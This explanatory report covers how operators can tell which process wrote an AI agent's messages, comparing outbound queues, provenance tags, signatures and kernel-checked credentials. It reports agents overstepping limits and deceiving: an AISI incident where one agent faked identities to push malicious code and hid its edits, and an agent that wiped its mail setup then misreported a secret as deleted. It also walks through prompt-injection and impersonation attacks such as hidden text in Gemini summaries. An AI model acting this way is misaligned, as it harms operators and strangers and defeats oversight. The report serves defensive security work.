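# How operators can tell who wrote a message from their AI agent: provenance tags, per-writer signatures and restricted outbound queues

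## How an AI agent's messages reach its operator

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading email, running commands or editing files. Some agents work only while a person is typing to them. Others run continuously on a home server or a rented machine, start tasks on a schedule, and send a message when something needs attention. The operator is the person or team that runs such an agent and receives its messages.

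The agent runtime is the software around the model. It calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output, stores the agent's memory and schedules its work. Within the runtime, the reasoning process calls the model and turns its output into messages and tool calls. The machine usually also runs background jobs, which are scripts or scheduled tasks that can send messages without calling the model, such as a nightly backup that sends a message when it fails.

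An agent's model and its background jobs often send messages to the same chat or inbox under the same name. An operator who reads that the backup needs a password cannot tell from the message alone whether the model wrote it, a script printed it or an intruder planted it. The problem is worse with always-on agents, which Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe as one long-lived process with the owner's identity, in which messaging, memory, scheduling and shell access all share the same authority.

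An intruder may not need access to the machine, because a language model takes in its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a group-chat post, and the model follows them. Some runtimes try to mark untrusted content. Maloyan and Namiot found that OpenClaw, an open-source runtime that people install on their own machines, wraps this content in special markers and adds a security notice, but that no later step in the runtime checks the markers. The protection therefore depends on how the model responds to the notice.

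### From a scheduled wake-up to the phone

A timer usually triggers messages that nobody asked for. In OpenClaw, it fires every 30 minutes by default. The runtime then sends the model a standing prompt to read a checklist file, follow it, and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, and the runtime drops the reply if it contains no more than 300 characters of other text. The runtime treats any other reply as an alert and sends it to a chat channel if the operator has configured one.

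Hermes Agent, a comparable runtime from the AI company Nous Research, checks for due jobs every 60 seconds. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, each job starts in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, but the agent's long-term memory files still load, so something the agent stored weeks ago can influence what it writes today.

The route from the model's reply to the phone differs between runtimes. TinyFat, a service that hosts personal agents, documents a simple one. TinyFat gives each agent a Linux container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), full shell access and an email address. Pieced together from TinyFat's *Architecture* and TinyFat's *The Outbox Pattern*, a scheduled message takes this path:

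1. At the set time the platform wakes the container and attaches its storage.
2. The runtime calls the model, and the model's output includes the text of a message.
3. A process in the container writes that text into a JSON file (a plain-text file of named fields) in the directory `/data/outbox/email/`, with the field `status` set to "pending".
4. A program called the router, which polls the directory about every five seconds, finds the file, checks its structure and passes the contents to Resend, an email-sending service.
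5. The router moves the file to a `sent` or `failed` directory. Resend delivers the email, and the operator's phone shows it.

The directory in step 3 is an outbound queue, which is a directory, table or service where messages wait to go to the operator. A process that puts a message in the queue is a writer. The router is a gateway, a program that takes messages from the queue, checks them and sends them.

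The third step determines who can send messages as the agent, and it has almost no safeguards. TinyFat's example creates the file with a one-line shell command. The platform processes every JSON file in the directory whose status is "pending", and the file can have any unique name. None of the fields identifies the writer. The required fields are the recipients, subject, body and status, and TinyFat's *Email JSON Reference* adds optional ones for copied recipients, threading, attachments and a session log.

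A message's writer can also supply the text of its session log, because the message format has a field for custom log content. An operator therefore can't assume that the log is a real record of the agent's session, which would help show where the message came from.

TinyFat's pages differ on the timing. According to the concept page, the router polls continuously, so a planted file would go out within seconds. According to the TinyFat field reference, the platform reads the directory after the agent's turn, so the file would go out once the agent finishes its next piece of work. The file-based outbox is a documented design, but TinyFat may no longer use it, since TinyFat slides show a system built on Cloudflare's workers, queue and containers.

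### Why agents send through a queue

TinyFat gives three reasons for this arrangement. If the email service fails, the file stays in place and the platform can retry. The operator can inspect each outgoing email as a file. The agent needs no email credentials because it only has to write a file.

Keeping the mail password out of the container improves security because code that takes over the container can't steal it. That code can still send messages, however, since anything with permission to write in the directory can send. Inspection also has limited benefit, because a file in the `sent` directory preserves what went out but its fields don't record which process produced it.

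Software engineers used this design well before AI agents, under the name "transactional outbox". A program stores a message, and a separate relay sends it later. In one version, the relay repeatedly checks a database table for messages. Richardson, a software architect who catalogues such designs, calls this a "polling publisher". TinyFat's router works in much the same way, but it checks a directory instead of a table.

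OpenClaw's *Message lifecycle refactor* describes how the runtime could acknowledge an incoming Telegram message, produce a reply, and then restart before sending it, so the reply was lost. The remedy was to store a record of the pending send before contacting the chat platform. But if the process dies after the platform accepts the message and before the runtime records that it did, the runtime may send the message again. Richardson also warns of such duplicates in *Pattern*. In Nous Research's Hermes, by contrast, if the gateway dies while sending a scheduled job's message, the runtime marks the outcome unknown and never retries. So an operator may see the same message twice, or miss one, with no attacker involved.

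NanoClaw, another agent runtime, uses a database instead of a directory like TinyFat's. NanoClaw's *Architecture* describes an agent that works inside a container and writes rows to a file called `outbound.db`. A host process outside the container reads the rows, checks that the agent may write to the named destination, and sends them. Each session has its own file, and each file can have only one writer because simultaneous writers could corrupt the database.

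That rule also narrows down where a message came from, which TinyFat's format does not do. But the file identifies only a container, which may have several programs running in it. The host also writes to `outbound.db` in two exceptional cases, so a reply in the agent's chat may not come from the agent. In one of those cases, the host blocks a command without waking the agent and sends a refusal.

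### Four messages from one home server

The rest of the discussion follows four messages from an invented agent that looks after a family's files on a home server. The runtime, a nightly backup script and add-ons all run under one user account, and all can write to the outbound queue. The gateway sends any message in the queue to the operator's phone.

| | What the operator reads | Who wrote it |
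|---|---|---|
| M1 | "The photo folder holds about 40 GB of duplicates. Delete them, or move them to the external disk?" | The reasoning process |
| M2 | "Backup failed at 03:00. External disk not mounted." | The backup script |
| M3 | "The backup storage account needs a new sign-in before tonight's run. Please sign in here," with a link | An attacker's code, which placed the file in the queue |
| M4 | The same words and the same link as M3 | The reasoning process, after it read a poisoned email |

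M1 is the ordinary case, and the operator has to answer it. M2 is just as legitimate, though no model was involved. Hermes supports such messages directly. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes how Hermes sends a scheduled script's printed output word for word to Telegram, Discord, Slack or Signal. The runtime sends no message if the script prints nothing, and sends an error alert if the script crashes or runs too long.

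M1 and M2 can be hard to distinguish. In an example from Nous Research, the operator asks the agent for a warning when memory runs low, and the agent writes a script and schedules it. The script then sends warnings without calling the model. For the purposes of this report, the background job is the writer of each warning, even though the model wrote the script.

M3 is an injected file write, meaning that an attacker, or code under an attacker's influence such as a tampered add-on, places a message file in the outbound queue. The message never passes through the model, so a better-behaved model would not prevent it. The link in M3 leads to a page that collects the operator's password, one of several things an attacker can gain by writing in the agent's name.

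M4 has the same wording but a different cause. An attacker sends an email disguised as a notice from the storage provider, with instructions for the agent. The reasoning process reads the email during an inbox check and passes the request on to the operator. Nobody has broken into the server, and the message comes from the same process that wrote M1.

The message can come days after the email that led to it. Maloyan and Namiot trace a related case through OpenClaw's source code. An attacker's email recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent stores a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The runtime treats the job as the owner's request. Maloyan and Namiot show that the code allows this attack, but they leave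 measuring its success rate to later work.

### The sending account and the writer

Email and chat systems authenticate the account that sends a message. All four messages leave through the same account, so the operator can't use those checks to tell who wrote each one.

Two standards handle most sender checks for email. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner publishes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has customers add both records to their domain's public settings to authorize sending. Neither record refers to a process on the customer's machine. If the home server's gateway sent M1 to M4 by email,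 all four, including M3, would pass both checks.

Pan's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* describes a hypothetical case in which a company's AI agent sends eighty thousand unwanted follow-up emails overnight, signed with the same DKIM key as the billing system's mail. When two programs send through the same domain with the same key, a valid DKIM signature does not show which program sent a message.

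Chat platforms work differently, but they also don't show which program posted a message. Telegram gives whoever registers a bot a secret token, and any program with that token can post as the bot. OpenClaw stores one token per bot account in its configuration. Scheduled scripts in Hermes (Nous Research) post with the credentials that the runtime already keeps on disk. M1 and M2 would therefore appear under the same name and picture.

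An operator could register a second Telegram bot for background jobs, since OpenClaw allows several Telegram accounts. This helps prevent confusion about which messages come from those jobs, but it does little against an attacker on the machine if one user account can read both bots' tokens or the gateway will send any file through either bot.

A label in the message's text is weaker still, because anyone who can write a message can type an identical label. By default, Nous Research's Hermes adds a header to scheduled messages that names the job, and the operator can turn it off. OpenClaw's developers planned an origin tag for messages about gateway failures but never built it. The tag was mainly meant to keep bots in a shared chat room from reacting to each other's error notices. Maloyan and Namiot examined the April 27, 2026 version of OpenClaw and judged that neither it nor Hermes came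 with a provenance mechanism strong enough to enforce anything.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Each message has to come with evidence of who wrote it, in a form that other writers cannot copy onto their own messages. Three standard cryptographic tools are relevant.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Maloyan and Namiot use SHA-256 to tie an owner's approval to one exact action, including its arguments and target, so the approval does not apply to an altered version. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who writes M3 can attach a correct hash of M3.

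A message authentication code adds a secret key. The writer computes a short code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and the gateway, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Without *k*, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for a new message. Because checking a code requires the same key as creating one, anyone who can check codes can also forge them. If the backup script and the reasoning process both used *k*, the code would show only that someone holding the key had written the message.

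A public-key signature uses two keys. The writer keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from that private key and *m* has not changed since. The public key cannot create signatures, so a gateway or a phone can check a message without being able to forge one. DKIM already works this way, but its key belongs to the domain rather than to the writer.

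If each writer on the home server had a private key that no other process could use, the signatures on M1 and M2 would verify under different public keys, and the attacker behind M3 would have no valid signature to attach. M4 would pass because the reasoning process did write it. An old copy of M1 sent again a month later would also pass, unless the signed data included a serial number, a time or something similar that the gateway could check.

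## What an attacker gains by writing in the agent's name

Social engineering means getting a person to do something that helps an attacker, usually by pretending to be someone that person trusts. Phishing is social engineering by email or chat. M3, the message that an attacker's code places in the home server's outbound queue, is a phishing message sent from the family's own machine.

An attacker who already has code on the server can still gain by sending the operator requests in the agent's name, because the operator can do things that the server can't. The operator knows passwords that no file on the machine contains, can approve a payment at the bank, and can sign in to accounts that the agent has never had access to.

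In M3, the attacker wants a password. With the same access, the attacker could ask the operator to open a link that installs software, pay an invoice for extra storage, or approve a command that the agent isn't allowed to run on its own. The attacker could also ask the operator to remove a safeguard, such as by exempting a folder from virus scans.

Giving an approval can do as much damage as giving away a password, and it can look safer to the person doing it. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign, investigated by the security company Huntress, in which attackers registered 468 devices of their own in the organizations' Microsoft identity systems. They used a sign-in method meant for televisions and printers. The attacker generates a short code, the victim types it into a genuine Microsoft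 page and signs in, and the attacker receives tokens that open the victim's account. A script then used those tokens to register a new device, which gave the attacker a credential that kept working after a password change.

The lure in that campaign was a supposed non-disclosure agreement, but an attacker writing as the home server's agent could use the same method. Checking the web address would not protect the operator, because the page belongs to Microsoft.

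### Why operators expect requests from an agent

A sign-in request stands out in a stranger's email but may not in a message from an agent, because asking the operator for things, as M1 does, is part of an agent's normal work.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how often agents ask. Early in 2026, the team set up six agents on OpenClaw, with virtual machines, email and Discord chats. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. This produced eleven case studies, most of them failures. The study aimed to show that certain failures can happen, so it gives no failure rates.

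In one finding that did not involve an attack, the agents rarely used scheduled tasks to work on their own, although they could have. They usually asked their operators for detailed instructions, even after an operator had told one of them to act autonomously. People also had to install missing software and help the agents open email accounts, and the agents passed suspicious emails on to their operators through Discord. Bugs in OpenClaw's scheduler may explain some of this, and other agents may ask for less. Still, an operator who had spent two weeks getting an agent's accounts to work would have little reason to be surprised by M3.

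The attacker behind M3 can also copy real details into the message. The planted code runs under the same user account as everything else on the server, so it can read the backup schedule and get the timing right in the phrase "before tonight's run".

The software security foundation OWASP calls this weakness "human-agent trust exploitation". It is ninth (ASI09) on a list of ten risks for AI agents that OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who introduced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarized the risk as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. A training page from the security company SecureFlag, *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, defines the risk more broadly. Its definition includes getting people to reveal sensitive information,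 so it also covers M3, and it includes agents whose poor design leads people to trust them too much, even with no attacker involved.

Snyk, another security company, links the category to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an example for six of them, but not for ASI09.

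### Four routes to the operator's phone

An attacker can message the operator under the agent's name in four ways. These differ in what the attacker has to obtain first, and that affects which defenses can stop them.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Example on the home server | Evidence discussed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen channel credential | The secret token or key for the agent's account | The attacker posts M3's text straight to Telegram with the bot's token | A large real exposure of agents' keys, with no confirmed misuse |
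| Injected file write | Permission to write to the outbound queue | M3 | No confirmed case |
| Attacker's text repeated by the agent | A way to get text in front of the model, such as an email | M4 | Demonstrations |
| Outside impostor | A way to contact the operator | A new bot with the same name and picture sends M3's text | Demonstrations, and real attacks that use similar methods without posing as an agent |

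### Stolen channel credentials

An attacker with a stolen token can bypass the outbound queue by sending messages from their own computer directly to the chat platform. The gateway never handles these messages, so it cannot reject them.

In early 2026, a fault at Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, exposed such credentials. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Publishing this kind of key is normal as long as the database also has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key opened the whole database. One table held the secret tokens of the site's registered agents, about 1.5 million in all. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

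Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on January 31, 2026, and the maintainer closed the last gap a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. Wiz reports no criminal misuse, but it says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of everything on the site during that period. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the hypothetical example of an impostor making a popular agent promote a cryptocurrency fraud.

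Moltbook's agents mostly wrote for a public site and for each other, so the exposure is not a direct example of someone deceiving an operator. But the stolen credential would work the same way in a private chat. Moltbook also had a version of the problem with M1 and M2. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Its database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents.

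When a company manages its agents centrally, one compromise can let an attacker impersonate many of them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in a company's account system, created from a template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (June 2026) demonstrates that an attacker who controls a blueprint can add a new credential to it. The attacker can then sign in as any agent that uses the blueprint, in any organization, without stealing a token for each one.

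### Injected file writes

Moltbook is again the closest real example of an injected file write like M3. After the first fix, outsiders could no longer read the sensitive tables, but they could still change the public ones. Wiz tested this by rewriting the title and text of an existing post without signing in. As in M3, the new text had not passed through any agent's model. But Wiz changed a published post, while M3's attacker adds a new message to a queue.

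An outsider may also be able to plant a file without breaking into the machine. Shapira and colleagues found that two agents, Mira and Doug, complied with most requests from people who were not their owners. The agents ran shell commands and created, stored and transferred files for these people, as long as the request did not look harmful. On a runtime with an outbox directory like TinyFat's, a stranger could ask such an agent to create a file there, and the router would send it to the operator.

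None of the incidents or demonstrations discussed here involved a forged file in an agent's outbound queue. This is only weak evidence that nobody has forged one, because a queue like TinyFat's keeps no record of who wrote a message. An operator who fell for a planted message might well blame the model, or never learn where the message came from.

### An attacker's text in the agent's own summary

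M4 requires less access than M3. The attacker sends an email and waits for the agent to repeat it.

Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes a demonstration of this with Google's Gemini model. A researcher had submitted it to 0DIN, a Mozilla program that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. The target was the Gmail feature that summarizes an email when the user clicks a button. The attack works as follows:

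1. The attacker adds a sentence to an email in white text with a font size of zero, so the reader sees only blank space.
2. The sentence is in the form of an administrator's instruction. It directs Gemini to end its summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call.
3. The user opens the email and clicks the button. Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the hidden sentence, and adds the warning to the summary word for word.
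4. If the user calls the number, the attacker can ask for the password over the phone.

The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. The user sees what looks like a warning from Google's own assistant about a Google password.

Figueroa does not say how many attempts were made or how many succeeded, so the demonstration shows that the flaw existed but not how reliably the attack worked. A reporter for Startup Daily also tested the flaw and found that an attacker could tailor the attack more precisely. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google was adding defenses and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack. That statement dates from July 2025 and covers only this attack, so it doesn't show whether attackers have since used the method on other agents.

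The Gemini user has asked for a summary and knows which email it describes. M4 is harder to judge because the agent sends it unprompted, and the operator may not know that it is based on an email.

Models vary widely in how well they resist attackers' instructions. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on the *Agents of Chaos* cases. Among the models that completed the full evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. The scenarios were few, and the paper also promotes its author's own security software. But the differences are large enough that operators can't assume their model will refuse, even if it's an expensive one.

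An attacker's text can reach an agent through a shared document as well as by email. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways.

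When the researcher reminded Ash to check which day it was, Ash followed the new rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, sent emails without authorization, and passed the link on to other agents without anyone telling it to. As with M4, Ash's own model wrote these messages, and they came from Ash's real accounts.

### Outside impostors

An outside impostor can create a new account with the agent's name and picture and write to the operator from there, without accessing the server or influencing the model. This works if the operator identifies the agent by its name.

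Shapira and colleagues tested the same trick with an agent, Ash, as the victim. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected the change from the account's permanent user ID and refused the researcher's requests. But in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files, and the researcher was able to reassign administrator access.

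The operator of the home server is in a similar position when a notification shows a name and a picture but no account ID. An attacker who takes over an agent the way the researcher took over Ash can also write to the real operator from the agent's real account.

An impostor can ask a company to approve a fake agent. In November 2026, news outlets reported on BluePhishing, a technique that researchers at the security company Proofpoint developed against Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. The attacker creates a malicious blueprint in their own Microsoft environment and sends an employee or administrator at the target company a link to a consent page. If that person approves, Microsoft's system adds the blueprint to the company's environment, where it can create up to 250 agent identities that can inherit its permissions. Proofpoint found that some inherited permissions don't appear in Entra's administration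 portal, so the company may not see everything it has approved.

Coverage differs on whether criminals have used BluePhishing. The headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) TechRadar article, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, suggests that they have. But IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* states that the research is a proof of concept, not a report of a criminal campaign. This report treats BluePhishing as a demonstration because IlSoftware.it's account is more specific and therefore safer to rely on.

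Researchers at Datadog Security Labs demonstrated a similar attack, called CoPhish, in 2025. The attacker uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a chatbot whose built-in "Login" button leads to a request for access to the visitor's account. If the visitor agrees, the chatbot can forward the resulting access token to the attacker. The attack is hard to recognize because the link leads to a legitimate Microsoft site, according to Techzine's *How attackers use Microsoft agents to steal OAuth tokens*.

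Both attacks depend on a person approving access. In the campaign that Huntress investigated, attackers already got people to approve access on genuine Microsoft pages. To pose as an agent, they would mainly need to change the story in the message.

### When the agent is the deceiver

In all four routes, the deception starts with an outside attacker. But in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caught agents trying to deceive people without being told to. The Institute published its findings on August 4, according to SC Media.

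AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

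Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. After someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

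AISI advises caution in interpreting the results because these models are not available to the public with open internet access and the filters off. In some runs, the task instructions were also wrong and implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. The wrong instructions can't fully explain the behavior, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional test.

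The agents targeted strangers, but an agent could also try to get its own operator's approval under false pretenses, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do with a stranger. As with M4, a valid signature on the message would not show that the request was honest.

An agent's message can also be false when nobody intends to deceive. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher asked the agent Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting it, so it wiped its local email setup instead and then reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the email still there.

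## Recording which process wrote a message

A provenance tag records which writer produced a message and under what circumstances, and is attached to that message. TinyFat's message format doesn't include one, but a developer could easily add one. How far an operator can trust the tag depends on which program fills it in.

A self-declared tag is one that the writer adds to identify itself. The backup script could add `"writer": "backup-script"` to its message file, and the gateway could show the tag on the phone. This would help the operator tell M1 from M2, because neither writer has a reason to use a false tag. But the attacker behind M3 can copy the tag as easily as they can copy a label in the message's text.

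With a receiver-assigned tag, the gateway gets a message's origin from the operating system and ignores any information about origin in the message itself. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records which account each process runs under. On Linux and macOS, each account has a number called the user ID, and each running process has a process ID. A program without administrator rights can't freely switch to another account's user ID.

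### File ownership and mail queues

When a process creates a file, the kernel records the process's user ID as the file's owner. A router like TinyFat's could check the owner of each message file before sending it. If the backup script had its own account, M2's file would belong to that account, whatever the file contained.

Postfix, a mail server for Unix-like systems, already works this way. According to its current documentation, a local program sends mail through the `sendmail` command. A helper called `postdrop` then places the message in a queue directory named `maildrop`, and a program called `pickup` collects it, checks it and passes it on.

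In the source code of an older version of Postfix's *pickup(8)*, the program reads the user ID of the message file's owner and logs it next to the sender address given in the message. It also adds a line containing "from userid" and the number to the email's header. Someone with user ID 1002 can claim a different sender address, but the header will still contain 1002.

Postfix originally let every local user write directly to the `maildrop` directory. According to Postfix's *Overview*, which covers earlier versions, a user could fill the directory with junk and try to crash the mail system. A user could also make a hard link (a second name for an existing file) to someone else's message so that Postfix delivered it more than once.

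Hard links are a problem for tags based on file ownership, because a linked file keeps its original owner. If the attacker's code on the home server could link an old copy of M1 back into the queue, the gateway would treat it as a new message from the reasoning process's account. Most current Linux distributions restrict hard links to other users' files, which makes this attack harder.

Postfix's file format gave it some protection. By one estimate for Postfix, fewer than one in 10¹² files linked unchanged into the queue from elsewhere would pass as a valid queue file. The format does not protect against an attacker who builds a file to fit it, and TinyFat publishes its format, so an attacker could learn how to build one.

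The Postfix developers eventually closed the directory. An earlier edition of the Postfix page left this choice to each site, but the later edition describes it as standard. Any user can run `postdrop`, a set-gid program, which means it runs with group rights the user may not have and can write to the directory even when the user cannot. The developers adopted it even though they write on the same page that set-gid programs cause more trouble than they are worth. qmail, another Unix mail server, also uses a privileged program to write to its queue, and puts the user ID of the account that ran the program in the email's header.

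Venema's *postdrop* documents two further settings. One lists the accounts that may submit mail. The other, added in version 3.6, lists the sender addresses that each account may claim. By default, any account may submit mail and claim any sender address.

File ownership has two other weaknesses. It identifies the account that created a file, not the one that last changed it, so an attacker with permission to edit M2's file could replace the text without changing the owner. Ownership can also be lost when a program reprocesses a message. When an administrator puts a message back in the Postfix queue, the file belongs to the mail system's own account, and `pickup` logs the earlier queue number so the administrator can trace it. An agent's gateway that retries a failed message by writing a new copy also has to carry over the original writer's identity.

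### Asking the kernel who is connected

A writer can also send its message directly to the gateway through a Unix domain socket, which connects two processes on the same machine. Arch Linux's *unix(7)* manual page documents two ways the receiving process can identify the sender.

The simpler one is an option called `SO_PEERCRED`. When the gateway requests it for an open connection, the kernel returns the process ID, user ID and group ID that the process at the other end had when it connected. These IDs aren't part of the message, so the writer can't edit them there.

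The other method attaches credentials to individual messages. The sender can specify the numbers, but the kernel checks them. An ordinary process must give its own process ID and one of its own user IDs, while a process with certain administrator privileges can give different ones. If the sender specifies nothing, the kernel fills in the sender's real numbers.

Other systems offer something similar to `SO_PEERCRED`. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* describes the BSD version as reliable because a process can affect the result only by connecting under a different identity. On macOS, according to Apple's *bsd/man/man4/unix.4*, a server can get its client's user ID and list of groups. A client can also check the server's identity, so the backup script could confirm that it had reached the real gateway before sending anything.

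A socket can have file permissions that control who may connect. Linux enforces them, but Arch Linux warns that some systems, including older versions of BSD, ignore them. Permissions also don't apply to Linux's "abstract" sockets, which have no file. A gateway should therefore check the user ID on every connection, even if the permissions look right.

### Two kinds of field in systemd's journal

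Many Linux distributions use systemd to start services and collect their logs in a journal. Each log entry can contain both fields that the program supplies and fields that the journal adds. According to systemd's documentation, the journal doesn't validate the program's fields. The names of the fields that the journal adds begin with an underscore, and the program can't alter those fields.

If the backup script also logged M2, its entry might include these fields:

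| Field | Filled in by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `SYSLOG_IDENTIFIER` | The script | `backup` |
| `_UID` | The journal | `1002` |
| `_EXE` | The journal | `/usr/bin/bash` |
| `_SYSTEMD_UNIT` | The journal | `nightly-backup.service` |
| `_SYSTEMD_INVOCATION_ID` | The journal | A random 128-bit number for this run |

Any program could log an entry with the identifier `backup`. The executable path is accurate but not very informative, because for a shell script it is the path of a general-purpose program such as Bash. The unit name identifies the service, and the invocation ID distinguishes tonight's run from last night's.

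When an administrator program writes a log entry on behalf of another process, systemd puts the other process's details in fields that start with `OBJECT_` and keeps the program's own details in the underscore fields. An agent's gateway could do the same when the runtime passes on a message from an add-on. The tag would then name both the runtime and the add-on, so the add-on's text would not look like the runtime's own.

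### One account for each writer

An operator can combine these mechanisms on the home server. The reasoning process, the backup script, the add-ons and the gateway each get their own system account. A message then takes this path:

1. When the server starts, systemd starts the gateway. Only the gateway's account can open the queue directory.
2. The gateway creates a submission socket in a separate directory. Other accounts can't change this directory, so they can't replace the socket with a fake one. The reasoning process and the backup script have permission to connect.
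3. A writer connects and submits the text of its message.
4. The gateway asks the kernel for the writer's user ID and process ID.
5. The gateway looks up the user ID in a table that the operator has set up. If the ID isn't there, the gateway rejects the message and logs the attempt. It also discards any field in which the writer describes its own origin.
6. The gateway stores the message in the queue with a tag and sends it.

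A program can inherit open files, environment variables and other settings from the program that starts it. If systemd starts the gateway, the agent runtime can't use these to interfere with it. Postfix similarly runs most of its programs under a master process with no parent-child connection to users' programs, so a hostile user can't interfere with them this way.

M2's tag might look like this:

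```
writer:      backup script
user ID:     1002
process ID:  48213
received:    03:00:07, message 5127
```

The first three messages would have different results:

| Message | Account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1001, reasoning process | The gateway tags it "reasoning process" and sends it |
| M2 | 1002, backup script | The gateway tags it "backup script" and sends it |
| M3, as a file in the queue | 1003, add-ons | The kernel refuses access to the directory |
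| M3, through the socket | 1003, add-ons | The kernel refuses the connection. If the permissions are wrong, the gateway rejects the message because account 1003 isn't in its table |

The operator may want to let add-ons send messages. M3 would then arrive tagged "add-on", and the operator could see that a request about the backup account had not come from the backup script. M4 would still be tagged "reasoning process".

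The socket's one disadvantage compared with a directory is that a writer can't submit a message while the gateway is stopped. `postdrop`, by contrast, can accept mail even when the rest of Postfix isn't running. The backup script would have to save M2 and try again later, or the operator might never learn that the backup had failed.

### How the tags can go wrong

**Shared accounts.** All of this depends on separate accounts. The home server as first described has only one, so the kernel would report the same user ID for M1, M2 and M3.

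**Reused process IDs.** Process IDs aren't a reliable way to tell programs apart under one account. The gateway could get the process ID from the kernel and look up which program it belongs to, but by then the process may have ended and the system may have given its number to another one. The documentation of a Rust library on docs.rs describes the process ID as "almost impossible to use correctly" for this reason. macOS doesn't provide it through this mechanism. A gateway can log the process ID to help with a later investigation, but it should identify the writer by user ID.

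**Child processes.** When one process starts another, the new process normally runs under the same account. If the runtime executes the model's shell commands under account 1001, any of those commands can connect to the gateway, which will tag the command's message "reasoning process". An attacker who gets the agent to run a command could send M3 this way. The runtime therefore has to run tools under an account that can't submit messages. The journal has a similar problem because, according to systemd's documentation, the printed output of a child process can appear with its parent's credentials.

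A process can also pass an open connection to another process. `SO_PEERCRED` returns the identity recorded when the connection was made, so the gateway would attribute the second process's messages to the first. The gateway can reduce this risk by closing each connection after one message.

**Jobs that the agent controls.** An operator learns little from a background job's tag if the agent can rewrite the job. An attacker who can influence a Hermes agent's model could get the agent to schedule a script that sends M3's text, and the gateway would correctly report that a scheduled job sent the message. On the home server, the reasoning process should not be able to edit the backup script or anything the script loads. Jobs that the agent creates could run under a separate account with their own tag, such as "job created by the agent".

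An agent that can start the backup script may be able to control part of the script's messages, even if it can't edit the script. For example, if the script accepts a folder name and repeats it in its error message, the agent could put text of its choice into a message from the script's account.

An attacker with full administrator rights can run programs under any account, replace the gateway or change its table. The operator can then no longer trust any tag that machine assigns. Even without such an attacker, the phone can't check the information the gateway received from the kernel, which is one reason to add signatures.

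### What OpenClaw and Claude Code record

OpenClaw labels some of the text that goes into its model. An OpenClaw agent can have several sessions, each with its own conversation history, and one session can send a prompt to another. OpenClaw gives this prompt the role "user", the same role as a message from the operator, to stay compatible with model providers. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, the runtime stores the label "inter_session" with the prompt. It also begins the text with a marker containing `isUser=false` and, if available, the session, channel and tool that the prompt came from.

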